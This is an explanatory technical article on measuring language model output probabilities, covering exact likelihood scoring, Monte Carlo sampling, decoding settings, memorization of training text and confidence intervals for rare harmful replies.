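# Measuring the probability of a language model's outputs: exact likelihoods and sampling

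## Output probabilities and the two ways of measuring them

An autoregressive language model, the kind behind most chatbots, produces text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a random draw then picks one. Because the model computes these probabilities explicitly, a question such as "how likely is this model to answer no?" has a definite answer, and there are two ways to find it. Exact scoring computes the probability of a given output from the model's own next-piece probabilities, with no random draws. Sampling runs the model many times and counts how often the output turns up. The two methods can give different numbers for what looks like the same question, often because they measure different quantities.

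### Tokens, logits and the end of a text

The pieces are tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them; Llama 1, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000. For a given text the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

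$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If three tokens have the logits 3.81, 1.39 and 0, and every other logit is so low that it hardly counts, the three powers are about 45, 4 and 1. They add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The natural logarithm of a token's probability is its logprob: −0.11 for a probability of 0.90, −3.91 for 0.02.

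To generate text, the software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text to sample the next. Decoding settings such as temperature can adjust the probabilities before each draw. Each token's probability therefore depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Generation stops when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token, which has a logit and a probability like any other token.

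*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) derives the probability of the end token as the conditional probability that a text is exactly a certain string, given that it begins with that string. If an analyst leaves the end token out of the calculation, the result is the probability that the output begins with the string, not the probability that the string is the whole output. The two can be very different, since a model that often goes on to explain its answer may begin with "No" half the time and almost never stop there.

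### The chain rule

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of an output $y$, the last of them being the end token. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It involves no approximation here, since, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out, modern language models are defined by this product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

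$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Software nearly always works with the sum of the token logprobs. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number to hold, while its logprob of about −139 is easy to store. Any particular long output is usually very improbable, even when the model's behaviour is easy to predict.

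To compute the sum, the analyst feeds the prompt and the finished output through the model together, without generating the text again. In a single forward pass (one run of the network over a text), the model computes a next-token distribution at every position, and the analyst reads off the probability of the token that actually comes next. This is called teacher forcing. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), for example, used it to get per-token logprobs under one model for completions sampled from another.

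All this holds for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer kind, fill in masked positions in no fixed order, and their sequence probabilities do not factor in this way. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which estimates the probability by repeatedly masking random positions of the text and averaging the results. One of the paper's baselines used 32 forward passes per text to produce such an estimate.

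### Sequence, string and event

A very small model can have so few possible outputs that they can all be listed. For example, the first token of its reply to a yes-or-no question might be "Yes" with probability 0.90, "No" with probability 0.08 and "Well" with probability 0.02. After "Yes" or "No" it always ends. After "Well" it writes "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and then ends. By the chain rule, the probabilities of the complete outputs are 0.90 for "Yes", 0.08 for "No", and 0.01 each for "Well yes" and "Well no".

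| Output | Calculation | Probability | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 × 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| No | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 | no |
| Well yes | 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.01 | yes |
| Well no | 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.01 | no |

The probability of a specific output can differ from the probability of an event that includes several outputs. In this example, the model outputs "No" with probability 0.08, but the event "the answer is no" has probability 0.09 because it also includes the output "Well no".

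The *sequence probability* is the probability of one particular sequence of tokens, given the prompt. This is what the chain rule computes, and it is the only one of the quantities here that a single forward pass gives exactly in general. The *string probability* is the probability of a text, whichever way the model happens to cut it into tokens; more than one token sequence can spell the same text, and the string probability adds them all up. In the small model each text has just one spelling, so string and sequence agree. The *event probability* is the probability that the output falls in a defined set $A$:

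$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x)$$

This is the ordinary usage in probability theory. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it for language models, treating an event as a set of token sequences.

A grader, which may be a rule, a classifier or a person, decides which outputs belong to the set. This can be harder than it looks. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a model reporting a coin toss. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" clearly belong together, but it is unclear where "probably heads" should go.

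Scoring only the obvious options and rescaling them to add up to one can give the wrong probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that the probabilities of the answer options add up to at most one, with the remainder on any other text. In the small model, "Yes" and "No" add up to 0.98. Dividing 0.08 by 0.98 gives 0.082 instead of 0.09, because rescaling is correct only if the outputs starting with "Well" split between yes and no in the same proportion as the others, and they split evenly.

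With real models the gap can be much wider. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Llama 1, given the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, had a probability of 0.1431 of continuing with the exact words of the novel. Two continuations that differed slightly from the novel had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the probability of reproducing the passage almost word for word is at least 0.3579, two and a half times the figure for the exact text. This is a lower bound because there are too many variants to score them all. For a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² sequences differ from the original in at most two tokens.

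An auditor usually wants the probability of an event, such as the model giving out dangerous information in any wording. A low probability for one wording is weak evidence of safety when thousands of others would do the same harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that scoring one specific harmful output takes a single forward pass but may not reflect how likely the model is to be useful to a malicious user. They add that repeated sampling comes closer to measuring that likelihood but takes far more compute. Most of their experiments used quantities computed from logprobs, which was reasonable for testing a forecasting method but gives weaker evidence about the behaviour itself.

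### Sampling the event

Sampling avoids the sum. The auditor draws $M$ outputs independently, grades each one, and takes the share that belongs to the event. This share is the Monte Carlo estimate. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the general theory: the estimate is right on average, and its variance falls in proportion to the number of samples. For an event with probability $P$ the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

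$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{M}}$$

With 100 samples from the small model, the auditor should expect 9 answers of "no". The standard error is the square root of 0.09 × 0.91 / 100, or about 2.9 percentage points, so a count of 6 or 12 would not be unusual. A hundred samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.08 from one of 0.09. With 10,000 samples, the standard error drops to about 0.29 points, which is small enough to tell them apart.

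Sampling can also miss an output entirely. The output "Well no" has probability 0.01, so it never appears in 37% of experiments with 100 samples. An auditor who knew it was possible could score "No" and "Well no" in two forward passes and get 0.09 with no sampling error. But this requires knowing which outputs to score, and a real model has an infinite set of possible texts. Re and colleagues note that summing over all of them is generally infeasible.

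The two methods also need different access to the model. Sampling needs only the model's outputs and a grader, so it works through any chat window. Exact scoring needs the probability of every token in the chosen output. Shilpika and colleagues observe that anyone who runs a model locally has these probabilities, but customers who buy access through a company's API often do not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of those they could reach returned log probabilities on request. These APIs list only the most likely tokens at each position, typically 20 according to *Auditing the Judge* (2026). That is enough to score a yes or no answer, but may be too few to score an unusual sentence, whose tokens may not be on the list.

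Neither method measures the probability that an output is true. Wagner and Abend point out that if a coin is biased towards heads, a model meant to predict correctly should output "heads" every time, even if the bias is slight.

### Uses

Detecting memorized text is one of the main applications, because a model that repeats its training data may expose private information or reproduce copyrighted works. The older test generates one output by choosing the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) and checks whether it matches the original. This test misses the *Gatsby* passage, although the model produces it word for word about one time in seven. When Cooper and colleagues applied their method to Wikipedia text and OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of passages counted as extractable word for word, and 2.57% when near-verbatim copies were included.

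Rare harmful outputs matter because models answer so many queries. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one such reply a day on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used a classifier to grade the replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced one greedy output for each, and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger figures mean that the probability of a harmful reply is above zero for many requests, not that it is high. With so many replies to grade, even a rare mistake by the classifier could also add a request to the count. *PosteriorBench* (Xun,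 Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives such work a firm reference point with a billion labelled responses from a small model, covering behaviours with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

Researchers who study the opinions and choices of models commonly read the logprobs of the option tokens ("1", "2" and so on) as a distribution of answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) calls this standard practice and adds that the resulting distributions are usually much sharper than those of human respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) samples open replies instead, partly because a first-token probability leaves no text to check, but its first-token results also supported the main findings. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares the two approaches on 32,000 ratings from 0 to 9. Across four concepts, the spread of the ratings, measured as entropy, was 0.85 to 1.54 bits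 when the experimenters averaged the digits, weighted by their token probabilities, and 0.87 to 1.69 bits when they sampled full answers. Ratings varied much less when they took only the most probable digit. The similar spread of the first two methods is encouraging, but two sets of ratings can be equally spread out and still disagree on individual items.

Detecting changes in a served model is the one case where the meaning of the output is irrelevant, so a few token probabilities are enough and no grader is needed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the problem as a hypothesis test in which an outside user decides whether the model's parameters have changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the logprobs of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, but none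 of the four providers they contacted would confirm or describe one.

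## Computing the exact probability of one output

To score an output exactly, an analyst needs the model's logits, the full prompt and the tokens of the output. The calculation takes one forward pass and some arithmetic:

1. Fix the prompt, with everything the software adds to it. Chat models expect a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Many models also expect a special start token at the very beginning.
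2. Append the output, if possible as the list of tokens the model generated, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence, with teacher forcing.
4. Pair the logits at each position with the token that comes next.
5. Apply the decoding settings to the logits, if the question concerns a model that runs with them.
6. Normalize with the softmax function and take the logprob of each output token.
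7. Add up these logprobs, leaving out the tokens of the prompt.
8. Decide whether the end token counts, which depends on whether the text has to be the whole output or only its beginning.

In the small yes-or-no model, the output "Well no" has three tokens: "Well", "no" and the end token. Their logprobs are −3.912, −0.693 and 0, which add up to −4.605. The probability of the output is therefore *e* to the power of −4.605, or 0.01.

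Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, fed each text to the model one token at a time and added up the logprobs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, pointed out that a single pass over the whole text yields the same logits, in less time than it takes to generate an answer. With Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, they scored 10,000 passages of 100 tokens in under four minutes on four GPUs. Hayes and colleagues note that the pass gives the logprobs at every position, so moving the boundary between prompt and output only changes which of them to add up. The analyst can also compute the probability under other decoding settings from the same logits.

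Hayes and colleagues also checked the computed values against sampling. They took 250 Wikipedia passages, generated 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and found that the sampled results matched the computed ones. The two can differ if the scoring and the sampling use different software.

### Common errors

It is easy to misalign logits and tokens by one position. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the correct pairing with the phrase "the orange cat", treating each word as one token. If "the" is the prompt, the logits at "the" contain the score for "orange", and the logits at "orange" contain the score for "cat". The logits at "cat" are needed only if the probability includes the end token. Code that pairs each set of logits with the token at its own position measures how likely the model was to write "orange" again right after "orange". The code raises no error and prints a very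 small number. A simple test is to score an output from greedy decoding. With the right alignment, every token has the highest logit in the set it is paired with.

Leaving out part of the template gives the output's probability under a different prompt. Even one token can have a visible effect. Hayes and colleagues scored their passages without a start token, which the Pythia tokenizer does not add by default. When Cooper and colleagues added it and repeated the experiment on Pythia 1B, the share of passages with a probability above zero rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, while the share that greedy decoding reproduced fell from 0.76% to 0.74%. These changes are small, but a chat template has more tokens and marks whose turn it is to write, so leaving it out could matter far more.

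Adding logprobs instead of multiplying probabilities avoids numerical underflow, which turns a very small product into zero. The exponentials in the softmax function can overflow if the logits are large, so standard routines first subtract the largest logit from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rounding seems to be less of a concern, since Cooper and colleagues saw no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic in their Pythia test.

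Analysts who rank answers often divide the summed logprob by the number of tokens, so that long answers are not penalized just for their length. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the output. For the small model's four possible outputs, the geometric means are 0.95, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.22, which add up to about 1.66, but the probabilities of all possible outputs cannot add up to more than 1.

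The difference grows with length. A passage of 50 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 has a geometric mean of 0.9, but its probability is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The model has to draw the right token 50 times in a row, which happens in only about one attempt in 194. For 100 such tokens, it happens in about one attempt in 38,000. A probability of 0.005 is very high for a particular 50-token text, because it means the model was close to certain at almost every step.

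### Decoding settings

Software that generates text often changes the next-token distribution before each draw. Temperature divides every logit by a number τ:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature τ of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the tokens that were already likely, and higher ones flatten the distribution. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

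Top-k and top-p both keep a set $S$ of likely tokens, remove the others and rescale the rest:

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p(i)}{\sum_{j \in S} p(j)} \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad p_S(i) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With top-k, $S$ contains the *k* most probable tokens. With top-p, also called nucleus sampling, $S$ is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen value *p*. The software recomputes $S$ at every position.

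In the small model, the first token is "Yes", "No" or "Well" with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and divides each by their total, 0.8168. "No" falls to 0.0078 and "Well" to 0.0005. Half of the outputs that begin with "Well" continue with "no", so the probability of the event "the answer is no" falls from 0.09 to about 0.008. Top-p 0.95, applied to the original probabilities, removes "Well" because "Yes" and "No" already total 0.98. The probability of "No" becomes 0.08 / 0.98, or 0.0816.

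| Decoding settings | "Yes" | "No" | "Well yes" | "Well no" | Event "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.9917 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0081 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.258 |
| Top-p 0.95 (or top-k with *k* = 2) | 0.9184 | 0.0816 | 0 | 0 | 0.0816 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

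The model is the same in every row. An auditor could report that it answers "no" 9% of the time, 26% of the time or never, and each figure would be correct for the settings used.

The adjustment has to be made at every token, before the logprobs are summed. Small changes multiply over a long output. If the 40 most probable tokens hold 98% of the probability at each position, top-k with *k* = 40 divides each of their probabilities by 0.98. A sequence of 50 tokens that all survive the cut is then 2.7 times as probable as it is under the raw distribution.

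If top-k or top-p sampling excludes even one token of a sequence, the whole sequence has a probability of zero. Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 passages from Enron emails that were part of Pythia's training data. With top-k at 40, roughly 9,000 of the passages had a probability of zero under Pythia 2.8B, and slightly fewer did with top-p at 0.9. With temperature 1 and no cut-off, every passage had a probability above zero.

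Loosening a setting can make a given output more or less likely. In the small model, "No" has a probability of 0 when *k* is 1, 0.0816 when *k* is 2, and 0.08 when *k* is 3. The last value is lower because "Well" then takes some of the probability. Hayes and colleagues say this is why their results for different settings do not fall into a strict order.

The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p can also change the probability. If it applies temperature 0.5 first, "Yes" has a probability of 0.992 and reaches the top-p threshold of 0.95 on its own, so "No" is removed. If it applies top-p first, "No" is kept and has a final probability of 0.0078.

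The raw probability describes the distribution the model has learned, and it suits comparisons between models or between versions of a prompt. The decoding-adjusted probability predicts how often a product with particular settings will give the output. An auditor who wants to know what users will see needs the adjusted figure, but it applies only to users who keep those settings, and anyone who runs an open model can change them. If an output has zero probability under top-p, the same model could still produce it without the cut-off. Recalculating takes little compute, so it makes sense to report the raw value along with several adjusted ones.

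### Verbatim memorization

Exact scoring is especially useful for studying verbatim memorization because the text to be scored is known in advance. The older greedy-decoding test, known as discoverable extraction, splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The prefix is the prompt, and the model has to reproduce the suffix. The suffix usually stops in the middle of a text, so the calculation leaves out the probability of the end token.

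Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage because of a single token. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the first 36 tokens of the suffix were each Pythia 12B's top choice, but the next was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore took a different token, and the text diverged from the original. Given the correct token at that point, the model would have had every remaining token as its top choice. With top-k sampling, the model produces the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

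The same happens with the *Great Gatsby* passage. In Cooper and colleagues' test, greedy decoding always returned the near-verbatim variant that was slightly more probable than the exact text.

Hayes and colleagues proposed a measure that takes repeated attempts into account. Let $q$ be the probability of the exact suffix under the chosen decoding settings. One attempt misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent attempts all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

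$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if this chance is at least $p$. Solving for the number of attempts gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For the *Gatsby* passage, with $q$ = 0.1431, five attempts give a better than even chance of producing it at least once, and 20 attempts give a 95% chance. The average wait is $1/q$, or about seven attempts, but all seven fail about a third of the time. For a passage with $q$ = 0.001, a 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts. If $q$ is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

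Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to the Enron emails, using top-k sampling with *k* = 40. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These higher rates count every passage with a probability above zero. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues call such a maximum a very loose upper bound on extraction of memorized text.

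For users who make only a few attempts, greedy decoding can overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with an even chance of appearing (*p* = 0.5) came close to the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per passage. For near-certainty (*p* = 0.999), it took more than 169. The choice of measure can also change which model has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts when the researchers held *p* fixed.

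A model might produce a passage by chance if given enough attempts. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that they treated as unseen. Of these, 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Chance therefore seems to explain only a small part of the result, although emails from the two sources may also differ in how predictable they are.

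### Memorized books

The average rate over a whole dataset can hide a book that a model has memorized almost entirely. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues scored 200 books with 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that spread through file sharing and was used by several developers as training data. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and the rest by hand, including well-known titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

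They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50, with temperature 1 and top-k at 40. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability is above a given threshold.

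| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

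A model does not necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. All three models had trained on Books3, but most models memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.001 threshold on only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, while its coverage of *Harry Potter* at that threshold was about 96%.

The results also depend on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low probability after one prefix is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized the text.

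Every window begins with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model can write out the book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately for *Harry Potter*. Starting from the first few words, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book with beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several likely continuations at each step. The model tended to produce the end token after each chapter, which would have stopped the text early, so the researchers replaced that token with the next chapter's heading.

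To check the threshold, they scored books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In the book they report in most detail, no passage came close to 0.001 except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers had left whole copyrighted books out of its training data, gave high probabilities to four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A high probability can therefore show that a model has memorized a text, but not which source the text came from.

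### How high is high enough

The threshold of 0.001 was a cautious choice for suffixes of 50 tokens, but no single threshold works for every length. A short phrase can be probable simply because it is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the threshold by comparison with similar text that the model was not trained on.

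One experiment used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token suffixes from the training data and 1.84% of those from the unseen text, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction can be explained without memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data.

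Exact probabilities allow a finer test than greedy decoding, which gives every text a probability of either 0 or 1. The researchers rank a passage's probability among those of the $N$ unseen passages. If $r$ of these score at least as high, the passage gets the value

$$\frac{1+r}{N+1}$$

and they claim memorization only if this value is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen beforehand. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest rate they can guarantee is about 0.02%. In one comparison, a suffix of ten tokens needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, and a suffix of 50 tokens needed only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee holds only if the unseen passages really are unseen and are otherwise like the ones under test.

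For individual books, they compared each title with a later one by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. They used the highest probability in the later book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four books lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. One comparison book per title is limited evidence, and this version of the test does not guarantee any false-positive rate, but the results suggest that a threshold of 0.001 misses much memorized text.

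Much of that text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in suffixes that had a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that has a probability too high for predictability to explain and that would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

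## Estimating a probability by drawing samples

Exact scoring works when the analyst knows which text to look for. When the event covers too many texts to list, the analyst has to rely on the Monte Carlo estimate $k/M$, where $M$ is the number of sampled replies and $k$ is the number in which the event occurs.

For rare events the standard error alone can mislead. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if the event's probability $P$ is 0.3, but if $P$ is 0.001 it is as large as the quantity itself. The relative error divides the standard error by $P$:

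$$\frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{MP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{MP}} \quad \text{for small } P$$

When the probability is small, the precision of its estimate depends on the expected number of hits, $MP$. Four expected hits give a relative error of 50%, 25 give 20%, and 100 give 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

### Confidence intervals and zero hits

The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with $k/M$ in place of the unknown $P$. It fails when there are no hits, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with 600 samples the interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time at $P$ = 0.1, but only 45.2% of the time at 0.001 and 5.8%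 at 0.0001. Nearly all the failures at 0.001 are experiments with no hits.

The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by working directly from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence, its lower limit $P_L$ is the probability at which $k$ or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $P_U$ is the probability at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{M} \binom{M}{i} P_L^{\,i}(1-P_L)^{M-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{M}{i} P_U^{\,i}(1-P_U)^{M-i} = 0.025$$

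With no hits, the lower limit is 0, and the second equation reduces to $(1-P_U)^M = 0.025$. The upper limit is then $1 - 0.025^{1/M}$, or about $3.7/M$.

If an event never occurs in $M$ samples, an auditor who only wants an upper limit $P_U$ on its probability can put the whole 5% on one side and solve $(1-P_U)^M = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the upper limit is about $3/M$ with 95% confidence. This result is called the rule of three.

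| Samples | Rule of three, no hits | Clopper-Pearson, no hits | Clopper-Pearson, one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 3% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | below 0.3% | 0 to 0.37% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 100,000 | below 0.003% | 0 to 0.0037% | 0.000025% to 0.0056% |

Finding no bad replies in a sample of 100 is therefore weak evidence of safety. The probability of a bad reply could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, a product that answers a million queries a day would give almost 30,000 bad replies in that time.

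The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke calculate that a margin of 40% either side of $P$ = 0.001 requires about 34,000 samples with this interval, compared with 24,000 with the Wald interval. They also find that the common intervals perform similarly once the sample is large enough to keep the margin within half of $P$. The choice of interval matters most when there are few hits, which is also when the Wald interval performs worst.

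In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) plotted 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability that one model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful replies, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped as they appeared. The table above gives a rough idea of the size of such jumps. After 1,000 replies with none harmful, the 95% upper limit is 0.37%, and a harmful next reply raises it to 0.56%.

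Neither pattern is a fault in the interval, since a count of zero cannot rule out a probability of zero. But a model sampled without a cut-off gives every text some probability, so the auditor knows that $P$ is above zero and wants to know how far above. In further experiments with a budget of only 1,000 generated tokens, Nazeri and colleagues found no hits by sampling, and the 95% upper limits ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. Limits that high correspond to between 11 and 95 complete replies. Nazeri and colleagues use these results to motivate a search method that does not rely on sampling to produce a hit.

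The jumps also make it risky to decide when to stop by watching the results. The 95% guarantee assumes the auditor fixed the number of samples beforehand. If the true probability is 0.01, an auditor who samples until the first hit and reports one divided by the number of replies will report 0.047 on average.

### Detecting an event and measuring it

Seeing an event once takes far fewer samples than measuring its probability. When the event's probability $P$ is small, about $3/P$ samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same formula as for repeated extraction attempts.

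A relative error of 10% requires about $100/P$ samples, or roughly 33 times as many.

| Event probability | Samples for a 95% chance of one hit | Samples for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 100 million |

Cooper and colleagues use this calculation in their study of near-verbatim copying and conclude that reliably estimating $P$ = 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Such an estimate still has a relative standard error of 10%, which means a 95% margin of about 20% either way. Reducing the relative standard error to 1% would take ten million samples.

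They also ran the experiment on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 7B reproduces almost word for word with a probability of about 0.01. After 30 samples, the 95% interval ran from 0 to more than 0.10, which is too wide to distinguish a model that never copies the passage from one that copies it a tenth of the time. The estimate stabilized only after thousands of samples.

To plan a sample size, the auditor has to guess $P$ in advance, at least to the nearest power of ten. If the true value is ten times lower than the guess, a study designed for a relative error of 10% will have an error of about 32%. A small pilot can show that an event is common, but a pilot without hits only gives an upper limit on $P$.

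Plain sampling becomes impractical in the last row of the table, where 100 million samples would equal 100 days of traffic for the product with a million queries a day. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing from a model that produces the event more often and then reweighting the results.

### Events that need sampling

Sampling takes a lot of computation, but it can estimate the probability of any event that a grader can recognize, however the model phrases the reply. The stored replies can also be graded again by a different rule to estimate the probability of another event, without generating new ones.

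Sampling also works on a complete system, where the result may depend on hidden reasoning, web searches or code the model runs before it answers. Repeating the whole process and counting outcomes averages over the variation in these steps, even if the company shows only the final answer and returns no logprobs. It can also measure outcomes that have no particular wording to score, such as a failed run. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports how many runs of GPT-4.1 on a multi-step task failed on each of several days.

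The measured rate describes the entire service, including its decoding settings, any filters and any instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. This makes it useful for predicting what users will see, but a change in the rate does not show which part of the service caused it.

### Grader error

The intervals above treat every grade as correct. In practice a grader makes two kinds of error, described by its sensitivity $s$, the share of true hits that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$, the share of all other replies that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the true probability and the rate of flags $R$:

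$$R = sP + f(1-P)$$

Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader flags every harmful reply but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In 10,000 replies, the auditor should expect one correct flag and about ten false ones, so the measured rate is about 11 in 10,000.

Drawing more samples narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value. A million replies would produce about 1,100 flags and a 95% interval of roughly 1,035 to 1,165 per million, but the true rate is 100 per million.

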